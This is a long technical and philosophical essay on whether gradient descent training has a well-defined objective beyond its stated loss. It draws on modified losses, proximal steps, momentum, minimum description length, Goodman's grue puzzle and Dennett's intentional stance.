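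The proximal law can also reproduce the steps exactly in cases where gradient flow usually cannot. *A characterization of proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) proves that a smooth map on an open convex region is a proximal step on some function if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The Jacobian of a gradient descent step, I − hH, is always symmetric, so the only condition is that hλ is at most 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the Hessian H. For the loss L = x + x²/2 + x²y/2, gradient flow on a modified loss close to L cannot reproduce the steps near the origin, but for small h there is a function whose proximal steps match them exactly.

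Once hλ exceeds 1, no function works with the proximal law, even one with jumps or infinite values. For x²/2 with h = 1.5, a parabola with curvature −2 satisfies the implicit equation, but the equation's solution maximizes the quantity that a proximal step should minimize. The proximal law therefore fails at the edge of stability, as gradient flow does.

Researchers use the equivalence to restore damaged images. They train a network to remove noise by taking a gradient step on a learned function, then alternate this step with one that pulls the image towards the recorded data. *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (2025) describes fine-tuning such a network with an extra loss term to obtain a proximal step. Hurault and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the alternation converges to a stationary point of the data term plus F, the proximal function of the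 denoising step.

The same calculation applies to training that alternates between two batches. Let L₁ = x²/2, L₂ = (x − 1)²/2 and h = 0.5. The position after each step on L₂ approaches 2/3, whereas L₁ + L₂ has its minimum at 1/2. The proximal function of L₂ is (x − 1)², and L₁ + (x − 1)² has its minimum at 2/3. So changing the update rule can produce a function whose minimum directly gives the limit of these positions, which the minimum of L₁ + L₂ does not.

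### Momentum as plain gradient descent

With momentum, the next position depends on the current velocity as well as the current position:

new x = x − h∇L(x) + hβv and new v = βv − ∇L(x).

The stated loss paired with this rule is again a perfect fit if we also know the starting velocity. We can also ask whether plain gradient descent on some other function would predict the positions. This at first seems impossible for a function of position alone, because two runs can pass through the same point at different velocities and then separate.

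Cattaneo and Shigida prove that one can, for a special set of runs. They assume that the first three derivatives of L are bounded, that the third doesn't change too abruptly, and that h is small enough. Building on work by Kovachki and Stuart, they consider a surface in the space of positions and velocities that assigns one velocity to each position. A run that starts on this surface stays on it. There, momentum is exactly plain gradient descent, with step size h/(1 − β), on a modified loss that begins

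L + [hβ/(2(1 − β)²)]‖∇L‖² + [h²β(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)⁴)]∇LᵀH∇L.

The full modified loss has no closed formula, but truncating its series at any order gives a function. If the law is gradient flow instead, a modified loss generally does not exist from the h² term onwards.

The reason for the difference lies in the Jacobians. We can write the momentum rule as

next x = (1 + β)x − h∇L(x) − β(previous x).

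At points on the surface, the current position determines the previous one through the inverse of the step. The Jacobian of the step therefore comes from adding and inverting symmetric matrices, and both operations preserve symmetry. Cattaneo and Shigida start with a symmetric guess, which stays symmetric as they repeatedly improve it. The Jacobian of a gradient flow is instead a product of matrices, so it is usually not symmetric.

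Runs that start off the surface approach it exponentially fast but never reach it. Most training starts at zero velocity, which is usually off the surface. The theorem doesn't cover parabolas, because their gradients are unbounded, but Cattaneo and Shigida solve that case directly. For x²/2 with β = 0.9 and h = 0.002, a run from x = 1 is on the surface if its velocity is −13.6. It then matches gradient descent with step size 0.02 on a parabola with curvature 1.324. A run that starts from the same point with zero velocity approaches the surface but ends up permanently about 15 steps behind, so it stays about 1.5 times as far from the minimum as the modified loss predicts.

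For runs that start at rest, Cattaneo and Shigida give a different exact description, which also covers random batches. Each step is plain gradient descent on its own modified loss, and these losses don't depend on where the run started. The description holds if hλ never exceeds (1 − √β)², which is about 0.0026 for β = 0.9. Momentum is stable on a parabola up to hλ = 2(1 + β), or 3.8, so the result leaves out nearly all of the stable range.

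They also show that this limit is the best possible. Above it, there is a parabola on which a run from x = 1 lands exactly on the minimum at some step while still moving. That run leaves the minimum at the next step, while a run that starts at the minimum stays there, so position alone can't predict the next step.

### How much of the penalty depends on the law

For momentum, most of the penalty on steep places remains if we replace gradient flow with plain gradient descent. The table gives the coefficient of ‖∇L‖² to first order in h. For momentum with β = 0.9, the laws in the last three rows use steps of 10h to match its longer steps.

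| Law of motion | Training by plain gradient descent | Training with momentum, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer's own rule | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0 | 45h |
| Gradient flow | h/4 | 47.5h |
| Proximal-point method | h/2 | 50h |

Under gradient flow, about 95 percent of momentum's penalty comes from its memory of earlier gradients, and the rest comes from using a continuous law. For plain gradient descent, the whole penalty comes from using a continuous law.

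With random batches, if we repeat Smith and colleagues' calculation of the average endpoint using gradient descent with step size h as the law, the ‖∇L‖² part of their penalty cancels, but the variance penalty remains. The variance causes the drift that Arditi and colleagues observed along a curve of minima, so switching from gradient flow to plain gradient descent on L doesn't remove that drift. We could remove it by including the actual sequence of batches in the law, since each batch loss then predicts its own step exactly.

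### Reasons to prefer one law

Gradient flow has no step size, so we can use it as the update rule for every run and see the effect of the step size h in the function. This helps explain why larger steps lead to different networks. If the update rule is gradient descent, the function is L at every step size, and h is in the rule. But choosing gradient flow only moves h from the rule into the function. Someone who expects an objective to stay the same when the learning rate changes has a reason to choose gradient descent.

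A stronger argument for gradient flow is that it is easier to analyse. If we use the exact pair to find where training will be after 10,000 steps, we generally have to take all 10,000 steps. With a flow, we can sometimes find the answer with calculus. Cohen and colleagues defend their central flow partly on these grounds, since a smooth curve is easier to analyse than an oscillating path. This is a good reason to study training with flows, but it isn't evidence that training follows the functions in them. Which law is more convenient also depends on the problem, and for image restoration it is sometimes the proximal law.

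Reading the training code doesn't settle the question, even though both the loss and the update rule are written in it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, by contrast, nobody can read a person's planner. Suppose one program takes gradient steps on x²/2 and another takes proximal steps on x², both with h = 0.5. From the same starting point, they produce the same parameters at every step. If we say that they have different objectives because their code differs, we are no longer using the predictive criterion, which depends only on the parameters. If we instead take the update rule from the code, the criterion just returns the loss that we could already read there.

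Using the same law for every optimizer is most useful when we want to compare them. If we pair each optimizer with its own rule, the function is always L, and we learn nothing by comparing them. Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of averaged flow for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which divides each parameter's step by the root of a running average of its squared gradients. They found that RMSProp's oscillations act as a penalty on curvature. When they removed this penalty from the flow, it moved into sharper regions, where it took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. We couldn't learn this just from knowing that L and the RMSProp rule reproduce every step. However, the flow for RMSProp also rescales each parameter's motion, so they are still comparing pairs of functions and laws.

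### The law as a convention

A defender of the predictive criterion can accept all of this and reply that some law has to be chosen first, because a function alone predicts no movement. Using the same law for every case would then be a convention, like choosing a unit of length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue similarly that inferring a person's reward function requires "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation can't supply. With gradient flow fixed in advance, the criterion yields claims that could be false, such as that the first modified loss predicts a small step better than L does.

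Changing the update rule can reverse which of two functions fits better, whereas changing from metres to feet never changes which of two mountains is higher. In the halving example, curvature 1.25 fits better than curvature 1 under gradient flow, but worse under gradient descent. So anyone who says that training penalizes steep places, or says how strong the penalty is, has to name the update rule.

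Claims about where training can stop are less sensitive. Under the conditions above, L and its proximal function F have the same stationary points. Cattaneo and Shigida prove the same for L and the modified loss for momentum. They also show that each minimum or saddle point of L keeps its type in the modified loss if none of the curvatures there is zero.

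## How should closeness of fit be traded against simplicity?

Closeness of fit can't single out a function by itself, because we can build an unlimited number of functions that fit almost any finite run exactly, even a list of random points. To exclude such functions, the predictive criterion has to reward simplicity as well as fit, and specify how much misfit to accept for a given gain in simplicity.

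Curve fitting has the same problem. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) points out that some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, but typically predicts new points from the same source very badly, usually because it bends to follow random errors.

A flexible function can also go wrong on data without noise. In the harmonic-number example with h = 1, y should move by ε/t in the step that starts at t, and the equation with one correction moves it at speed ε(1/t + 1/(2t²)). Suppose we replace the calculated coefficient, 1/2, with whatever value fits the first step exactly, which is 0.614. The errors in y, divided by ε, are then:

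| Step starts at | Calculated coefficient | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | −0.0569 | 0 |
| t = 2 | −0.0112 | 0.0077 |
| t = 3 | −0.0040 | 0.0055 |
| t = 10 | −0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The fitted coefficient is better for the first two steps and worse from the third onwards. It makes up for the missing higher corrections, which matter at t = 1 but shrink quickly as t grows.

### What the standard criteria penalize

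Statisticians have several rules for trading fit against simplicity. Most of them apply to models in the statistical sense, where a model is a family of probability distributions with k adjustable parameters. Its maximum likelihood is the highest probability it can give the data when we adjust the parameters freely. Akaike's criterion, from the early 1970s, chooses the model for which

log(maximum likelihood) − k

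is largest. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended it as an explanation of why simplicity matters in science. A model with many parameters partly fits the random errors in one sample, and those errors won't recur in the next. Its fit to the old data therefore overstates how well it will predict new data, and the penalty k estimates by how much.

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, asked instead which model is most probable given the data. His Bayesian information criterion replaces Akaike's penalty, k, with ½k log n, where n is the number of observations. The new penalty is larger than Akaike's when there are at least eight observations. With 1,000 observations, the penalty per parameter is about 3.5 instead of 1. Schwarz proves the result for large samples of independent observations from a single distribution.

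Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that lets us write down the observed sequence in the fewest digits, a principle called minimum description length. In its simplest version, we choose the hypothesis with the smallest total of the bits needed to state it and the bits needed to describe the data with its help. Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. A one-line program prints it, so its description is very short, whereas the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

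For large samples and a fixed number of parameters, Rissanen's first version gives the same penalty as Schwarz's. Later versions measure how wide a range of data a model can fit, which depends on more than the number of parameters. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two formulas for how bright a light seems, Fechner's and Stevens's. Each has two parameters, so both of the earlier penalties treat them as equally simple. But when the experimenters generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula, Stevens's fitted them better in 67 percent of trials.

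### Training without noise

When every step uses all the data, training is deterministic. The gap between a run and a modified flow is a systematic error. It is the same whenever training returns to the same point, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove it. The steps also aren't independent, since each starts where the last one ended. Schwarz's assumptions therefore fail, and Forster and Sober's argument doesn't apply because there are no random errors.

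Penalties on the number of parameters are also the same for every candidate, because L and h determine every coefficient in the corrections. An equation with six corrections has no more fitted parameters than an equation with none. Since k, the number of fitted parameters, is zero for every candidate, ranking by Akaike's or Schwarz's criterion is the same as ranking by fit.

If we do fit parameters, these criteria can penalize them too little. Suppose a contrived function with a million fitted parameters reproduces a run exactly, and we estimate the size of the noise from the misfit. The estimate is zero, so the likelihood is infinite and no finite penalty can offset it.

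Description length still makes sense here because it doesn't require random noise. Grünwald explains that "noise" in this approach means the bits we still need to describe the data once we have the model. This noise depends only on the model and the observed data, and there may always be another model under which the same data aren't noisy at all.

Description length doesn't automatically favour a short series. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, use a measure of complexity that is zero for a model containing a single distribution. A truncated equation with a fixed allowance for error is such a model, so the only extra bits are those that identify the truncation. If we treat eight truncations alike, identifying any of them takes three bits, and fit alone decides between them. To prefer fewer corrections, we have to choose a code that uses more bits for longer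 series.

Another reason for caution is Grünwald's report that description-length and Bayesian methods sometimes choose a poor approximation when no candidate represents the source of the data well. Truncated flows are all such candidates, because gradient descent produced the steps.

### A price for each correction

Suppose we count each correction as 20 bits, an arbitrary figure, in the harmonic-number example with h = 1. The earlier table of partial sums gives the error in the speed of y at t = 1, divided by ε, for each stopping point. With no corrections, this value is 0.645. If we want the speed to within 0.001, that is 645 units of 0.001, and writing down a number of that size takes about log₂ 645 ≈ 9.3 bits. We ignore the sign, which takes the same number of bits for every candidate.

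| Highest power of h | Corrections | Bits per prediction | Total for 5 predictions | Total for 15 | Total for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 47 | 140 | 933 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.2 | 56 | 128 | 738 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 62 | 107 | 484 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 78 | 113 | 414 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.6 | 98 | 134 | 441 |

With 5 predictions, using no corrections takes the fewest bits. The best choice moves to the second power at 9 predictions and to the fourth at 23. It never goes further, because the sixth power takes another 20 bits and fits slightly worse. We have to trade fit against simplicity only up to the point of optimal truncation, because beyond it the shorter series is simpler and also fits better.

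Description length behaves differently with a series that converges. Grünwald considers fitting polynomials to noisy data from the exponential function. The chosen degree keeps rising as data accumulate, because polynomials can approximate the function as closely as we like.

In the table, using exactly one correction is never the best choice. The first correction saves 2.2 bits per prediction and the second saves 2.7, so whenever the first saves enough to justify the added complexity, the second does too. In this example, the equation with one correction is gradient flow on Barrett and Dherin's modified loss.

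The limit at the fourth power depends on our decision to predict the speed. A training run records only positions, and if we measure the error in y after the first step instead, the errors come to 8.3, 5.8, 2.5, 1.1 and 0.8 bits. The sixth power is now slightly better than the fourth, and the eighth is worse than both, so we could go up to the sixth power but no higher.

### Tolerance, step size and horizon

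Tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 3.3 bits to every per-prediction figure in the table and leaves the choices unchanged. Loosening it can change them, because an error within the tolerance adds no bits. At a tolerance of 0.1, each prediction of the speed takes 2.7 bits with no corrections, 0.5 with one and none with two. A single correction then takes the fewest bits in total for anything from 10 to 37 predictions.

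The step size matters more. Here are the costs per prediction of the speed at t = 1, again to within 0.001:

| Step size | Power 0 | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 4 | Highest power ever worth adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With h = 0.01, the first modified loss is accurate enough, and with h = 0.001 even that modification is unnecessary. If the tolerance is very tight, however, smaller steps can justify more terms, because more terms of the series remain useful. With h = 0.5 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, terms up to the twelfth power can improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity, though the last one saves only about a hundredth of a bit per prediction.

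The first table assumes that we correct every prediction separately, but all those predictions concern t = 1, where the error is the same each time. A better code would record the correction once and reuse it. To justify another term in the series, we need predictions at different places, such as the successive steps of one long run.

Suppose a run starts at t = 1, we restart the flow at every step, and we count the bits needed to encode the errors in y to within 0.001. With no corrections, the errors take 54 bits in total before they fall within the tolerance after 22 steps. With one correction they take 12 bits, and with two they take 2.5. Adding 20 bits per correction gives totals of 54, 32 and 42.5 bits. One correction gives the lowest total from the sixth step on, however long the run lasts. Later steps give no further reason to add a second correction, because the equation with one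 already predicts them well enough.

The errors without any corrections also follow a pattern. They are close to ε/(2t²), the speed that the first correction adds. Finding a shorter description of the errors left by each truncation leads to the next correction, until the series stops improving.

For a network, the length of a correction's formula hardly matters. A run of 1,000 steps with 100,000 parameters contains 100 million numbers. If a correction saves a tenth of a bit on each, it saves 10 million bits, far more than it takes to write down the formula. Minimizing description length then means choosing the best fit, unless the errors are already within the tolerance. If we insist on a function, though, we may have few candidates, because the corrections after the first usually don't come from a modified loss.

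A fixed complexity penalty per correction is also questionable. Hairer and Lubich's fifteen-line program finds the corrections in one variable at every order. Once the description includes such a program, a longer series needs only the few extra bits to write a higher stopping point, so the tenth correction adds almost nothing to the description's length, though it takes a great deal of computation. Cohen and colleagues made a more practical trade when they left the first correction out of the central flow for simplicity.

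### The stated loss as a competitor

If we allow the stated loss L with its own update rule as a candidate, it scores better than all these flows, because it fits exactly and has no errors to penalize. It is also shorter to state, because we calculate each modified loss from L and h, so describing one requires L, h and the corrections. Changing the tolerance, the step size or the length of the run doesn't reverse this. At best, gradient flow on L scores about the same, when the tolerance is so loose that it fits without corrections.

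For a short run, a plain list of positions can still be shorter than a statement of the loss L. A statement of L has to include the training data, and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 take about 1.2 billion bits without compression. Listing the positions of a network with 100,000 parameters takes 3.2 million bits per step at ordinary precision. For runs of fewer than about 380 steps, the list is shorter than L, and so is a contrived function built around the list. To rule out such functions, we have to use longer runs, require predictions from many starting points, or treat the training data as already known.

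### Simple in which language?

Description length depends on the language used, and Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows how serious this is. Call something grue if we examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if we don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds we first examine after that date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the puzzle means that we can learn by induction only if we distinguish the predicates we may project onto new cases from those we may not.

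The same puzzle arises for training. We define the switched gradient as the gradient of L up to step 10,000 and its negative afterwards. In a language that has a word for the switched gradient but none for the gradient, "subtract h times the switched gradient" is a short rule, while ordinary gradient descent needs an extra clause about step 10,000. Both rules fit the first 10,000 steps perfectly.

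The choice of language can also reverse which of L and its modified loss looks simpler. Suppose a language's basic term is M = L + (h/4)‖∇L‖². Then L is M − (h/4)‖∇M‖² plus further terms in h², h³ and so on, so L looks like the loss with corrections.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce a given data set differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. So with enough data, the choice of language should stop mattering. But Grünwald warns that the theorem has little bearing on small samples, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the constant "can be arbitrarily large".

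This reply helps more when one candidate fits better than the other. In the first table, stopping at the fourth power instead of the second saves 0.9 bits per prediction. If the extra term took 1,000 more bits to write in another language, the switch to the fourth power would come at about 1,130 predictions instead of 23. When two candidates fit equally well, more data can never outweigh the constant. For h = 0.5, gradient descent on x²/2 and the proximal-point method on x² produce the same positions at every step. The formula x² is shorter, but gradient descent is the shorter rule unless the language has a built-in command for minimizing a function. Only simplicity can break such a tie, and the result depends on the language.

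Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness by denying that we are free to choose any code. For a finite list of well-behaved parametric models, the modern theory prescribes the code, and relabelling the parameters doesn't change the result. This is a good answer when we compare families of curves. It helps less here because each of our candidates is a single function with a single rule, and the theory doesn't determine the code length for naming it.

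### Simplicity and the choice of pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity fails to identify a person's preferences even in a reasonable programming language. They measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function together, as the length of the shortest program that produces both. Any pair that reproduces the person's behaviour can't be much simpler than that behaviour, because the behaviour can be computed from the pair. But adding a few instructions to a description of the behaviour is enough to produce absurd pairs. In one, the planner ignores the reward. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

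These pairs are therefore close to the minimum possible complexity. A pair we would find reasonable also has to record the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they would pay for wine or chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a pair is probably more complex, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs. Simplicity also can't distinguish a reasonable pair from its reverse. Yet people often agree about one another's preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share normative assumptions beyond simplicity.

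Training has similar pairs of a function and a rule. One sets the function to zero and uses the rule "ignore the function and subtract h times the gradient of L", which moves L from the function into the rule. Two others are the tilted planes that change at every step and ascent on −L. All of these reproduce the run, and each takes only a little more space to write than L with gradient descent.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, simplicity counts against a person's real preferences because the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones. That part of their argument doesn't carry over to the stated loss, since L with gradient descent seems to be about as short as any exact pair. In most programming languages, simplicity would slightly favour the stated loss, but a small change of language could reverse that.

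### Restricting the vocabulary

Philosophers have also tried to balance simplicity against other virtues in explaining what a law of nature is. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, asked what distinguishes a law from an accidental regularity. Among all systems of true statements about the world, some are simple but say little, and others say a great deal but are very long. On Lewis's account, the laws are the regularities in the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength, which is the amount of information the system contains.

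Lewis noticed that a trick like Goodman's could make any system look simple, however complicated it is. For any system, one can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the system is true and to nothing in other worlds. The single axiom "everything is F" then states the whole system. Lewis therefore compares systems only when their basic vocabulary refers to perfectly natural properties, which are roughly the fundamental ones. Lewis admits that it is still hard to say what simplicity is, but holds that the problem is no longer hopeless.

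The remedy would rule out both "grue" and the switched gradient. In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) lists three possible objections to "grue": it is unnatural, it refers to a time, and we define it from other colour words. The last two are weaker because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would define "green" from them, and would have to mention a time to do so.

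For training, a natural vocabulary might consist of the operations the computer performs, such as taking the gradient of L, multiplying by h and subtracting. In that vocabulary, gradient descent on L is clearly the simplest exact description. But this takes the vocabulary from the training code, which the predictive criterion doesn't allow. A physicist might find differential equations more natural and start with gradient flow. We can't determine from the recorded positions which vocabulary is right.

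Lewis's competition also differs from ours in admitting only systems that are entirely true. Gradient flow on a truncated modified loss gets the positions slightly wrong, so it can't enter. We could instead enter a weaker statement that is true. In the harmonic-number example with h = 1, for instance, every step from t = 1 onwards ends within 0.002ε of where the flow truncated at h⁶ leads. But this statement would lose to the exact rule, which is more informative and shorter to state.

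Critics of Lewis object that physicists' best theory might not use the natural properties, in which case its laws wouldn't be the real ones. Sider (2024), in *Accept no substitutes*, replies that this is an ordinary risk, since physicists can reason perfectly from misleading evidence and still be wrong. Sider also discusses the worry that there may be many reasonable ways to measure simplicity and strength and to balance them. Lewis hoped that in the actual world they would all select the same laws. Sider thinks such agreement would make the laws objective, and that it can be a matter of degree.

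For training too, once we have settled which error to measure, any scheme that penalizes misfit and extra terms will rule out a series that continues past its most accurate point. If the run is long enough, it will also rule out a function built around the list of positions. But reasonable schemes differ on whether to use no corrections, one or several. In the harmonic-number example, Barrett and Dherin's modified loss is the best choice for a single long run when the penalty is 20 bits per correction, but the second correction is worth adding if the penalty falls below about 10 bits.

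## Does a best-fitting function deserve to be called the objective?

Even if we agree on a law of motion, a measure of error and a penalty for complexity, and one function scores best, we can still ask whether that function is the objective of training or only describes where the parameters go. On the interpretive view, there is no difference, because having a goal just means behaving in a way that others can predict well by ascribing that goal. On the design view, the objective is the loss that the training code computes, and the corrections describe how training falls short of minimizing it. On the deflationary view, different descriptions are useful for different orders, tolerances and time scales, and no further fact determines which one gives the objective.

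### Having a goal as being predictable

The interpretive view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes a method of prediction called the intentional strategy. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs and desires.

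The stated loss L and the gradient descent rule predict every step exactly, so L seems to be the best interpretation if the best one is the most predictive. But Dennett (1991) doesn't think an exact low-level description makes other descriptions false. His example in *Real Patterns* is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, one can build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. The rule predicts every cell, but using it means calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of time steps. Someone who recognizes a chess player can guess the next move in their head. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot.

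A modified loss passes this test because it can describe a long training run more briefly than a list of positions. But using it to predict a network's path usually takes no less computation than training the network. Rosca and colleagues had to simulate each training step with far smaller steps, which takes more computation than the training itself.

Using a best-fitting function can take much less computation than following the exact rule if we only want to know where training ends. Arditi and colleagues predicted the final multipliers on paper by minimizing their added term. To get them from the exact rule, we would have to carry out the whole run.

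Dennett allows that there is sometimes no single best interpretation. Two observers, Jones and Brown, might ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same woman, and each might usually predict her correctly and dismiss the failures as noise. If their successes and failures follow no pattern that would help either of them improve, Dennett says no deeper fact settles which account describes her real beliefs.

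Similarly, in the model with two numbers, the original loss gave better predictions over one step, while the loss with the added term gave better predictions over thousands. These successes do follow a pattern, so we know which function to use for which question. But on the interpretive view, this means training has a different objective at each time scale.

### Formal measures of goal-directedness

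Several researchers have turned Dennett's idea into calculations. They designed their methods for agents in an environment, but the methods show how much one has to specify before one can infer a goal from behaviour.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The user of the method decides which variables are the mouse's decisions and which outcomes it might care about. The user then models the mouse as choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues utility. The score is how much better this model, with the best-fitting β, predicts the mouse's actions than random guessing does. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that goes there 80 percent of the time scores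 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged. The number can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it. The same ambiguity arises in training, because ascent on −L takes the same steps as descent on L.

If we don't know an agent's utility function, we can search a class of functions for the one that best fits its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues did this for agents that crossed a small grid to reach a goal region. When the region was larger, the agents still went to its nearest squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares fit their behaviour better than the reward they were actually optimizing.

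Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, first ask whether ascribing a goal is worthwhile at all. They compare two explanations for how an object moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One is that the object is an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. The other is that it is a device, which reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it. Their method starts from even odds and updates them with Bayes' rule. When the object went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to 1 that it was a device.

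In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether a system's dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs, updating them by Bayes' rule and acting optimally for a given goal. They don't compare predictions.

| Method | What the user fixes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Decisions, possible targets, environment, model of behaviour | A score for each function, with ties |
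| Orseau and colleagues | Possible goals and devices, their prior probabilities, environment, model of behaviour | The probability of an agent, and of each goal |
| Biehl and Virgo | A decision problem, including its goal | Whether the system fits that goal |

None of these methods finds a single function from behaviour alone. Each also needs a rule that turns a goal into behaviour, the counterpart of the law of motion in the predictive criterion. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Dennett would accept that we are free to choose how to interpret a system, but he insists that how well an interpretation predicts is an objective fact.

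### Does a stone have an objective?

A common objection to the interpretive view is that it gives everything a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system in their framework can be interpreted in terms of belief-like and desire-like states, though the interpretation may be trivial.

A thrown stone takes the path with the least action among all paths with the same endpoints and duration. The action is the stone's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the flight. A stone sinking through honey is even more like training. If we ignore its inertia, its velocity is proportional to minus the gradient of its potential energy, so gradient flow predicts its path. If a good fit to gradient flow were enough to make a function an objective, potential energy would be this stone's objective.

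Dennett discusses a similar case, a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The interpretation correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to match. Orseau and colleagues make a related point about a falling stone. If we say it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so using Newton's laws directly is easier.

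This suggests that a goal should count only if it lets us describe a system more briefly than we could without it. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the game of Go, easily meets this standard, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would consist mostly of a huge list of weights. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". Gradient descent is more like the thermostat, because the rule "subtract h times the gradient of L" is about as short as any description that mentions a goal.

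The comparison also depends on how we measure the length of a description. In a general-purpose programming language, a mechanical description can include a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. The description in terms of a goal can therefore be shorter by at most the length of that program, however long the behaviour continues. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting computation time, but this can penalize mechanical descriptions so heavily that everything looks like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalizing complex goals more, such as by counting each bit of a goal's description twice.

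Compression is more helpful when we describe many runs together. Dennett imagines Martians who use physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but who miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. Someone who simulates a single training run can likewise miss that gradient descent, momentum and Adam usually reach low values of L from many starting points and at many step sizes. The goal "reduce L" summarizes all these runs, but a modified loss doesn't because it changes with the optimizer and the step size, and Adam's common settings reverse the penalty.

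This favours calling L the goal, but it gives training a goal only in the sense that a sinking stone has one. Stones also tend to end up low, wherever they start and whatever they sink through.

A defender of the predictive criterion can reply that it is meant to identify the objective of training, assuming there is one, and not to decide which processes have objectives. The answer is still trivial for a single run, but much less so if gradient flow on one smooth function has to predict the runs from every starting point.

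### The loss written in the code

On the design view, lowering the learning rate halfway through a run doesn't change the objective, and neither does switching from gradient descent to Adam, so the answer is more stable than the one the predictive criterion gives. Under this view, a program that takes gradient steps on x²/2 also has a different objective from one that takes proximal steps on x², even when their parameters are the same at every step.

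But the code doesn't always clearly separate the objective from the update rule. To discourage large parameters, a programmer can add (c/2)‖x‖² to the loss, or leave the loss alone and multiply the parameters by 1 − hc in each update. With plain gradient descent, the two programs produce identical parameters. If the objective is whatever the loss function in the code computes, moving this term from the loss to the update changes the objective without changing the training.

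Programmers usually want good performance on new data, and a low training loss is only a means to that. Smith and colleagues, for example, chose their step sizes by test accuracy, which fell when they replaced each large step with many small ones. If programmers choose large steps because they work better on new data, the effects of those steps are part of the design, and calling them imperfections is misleading.

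The word "imperfectly" also implies a standard of comparison. Gradient descent departs from gradient flow on L, but it follows its own update rule exactly. On the design view, we can therefore identify L without choosing a law of motion, but we need one to specify which departures the corrections account for.

### Approximation and idealisation

A distinction from the philosophy of science helps us compare the two views. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses "approximation" for an inexact description of a real system, and "idealization" for another system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For example, a body of unit mass falling from rest through air with a small friction coefficient k has speed

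gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Early in the fall, "its speed is gt" is a good approximation. A body falling in a vacuum has a speed of exactly gt, so the vacuum fall is an idealisation. The formula is the same, but we have introduced a second system.

Each step of gradient descent ends within order h³ of where gradient flow on the modified loss L + (h/4)‖∇L‖² leads. This statement is an approximation of gradient descent's behaviour. The flow itself is an idealisation, a different system that descends exactly on the modified loss. If we call the modified loss the objective of training, we attribute a property of the flow to gradient descent.

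Only some properties of gradient flow on the modified loss carry over to gradient descent. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not how it floats. Gradient flow never raises the modified loss, but gradient descent can. On a parabola with curvature λ and step size h, if hλ is above 2, every gradient descent step that starts anywhere but the minimum raises the modified loss.

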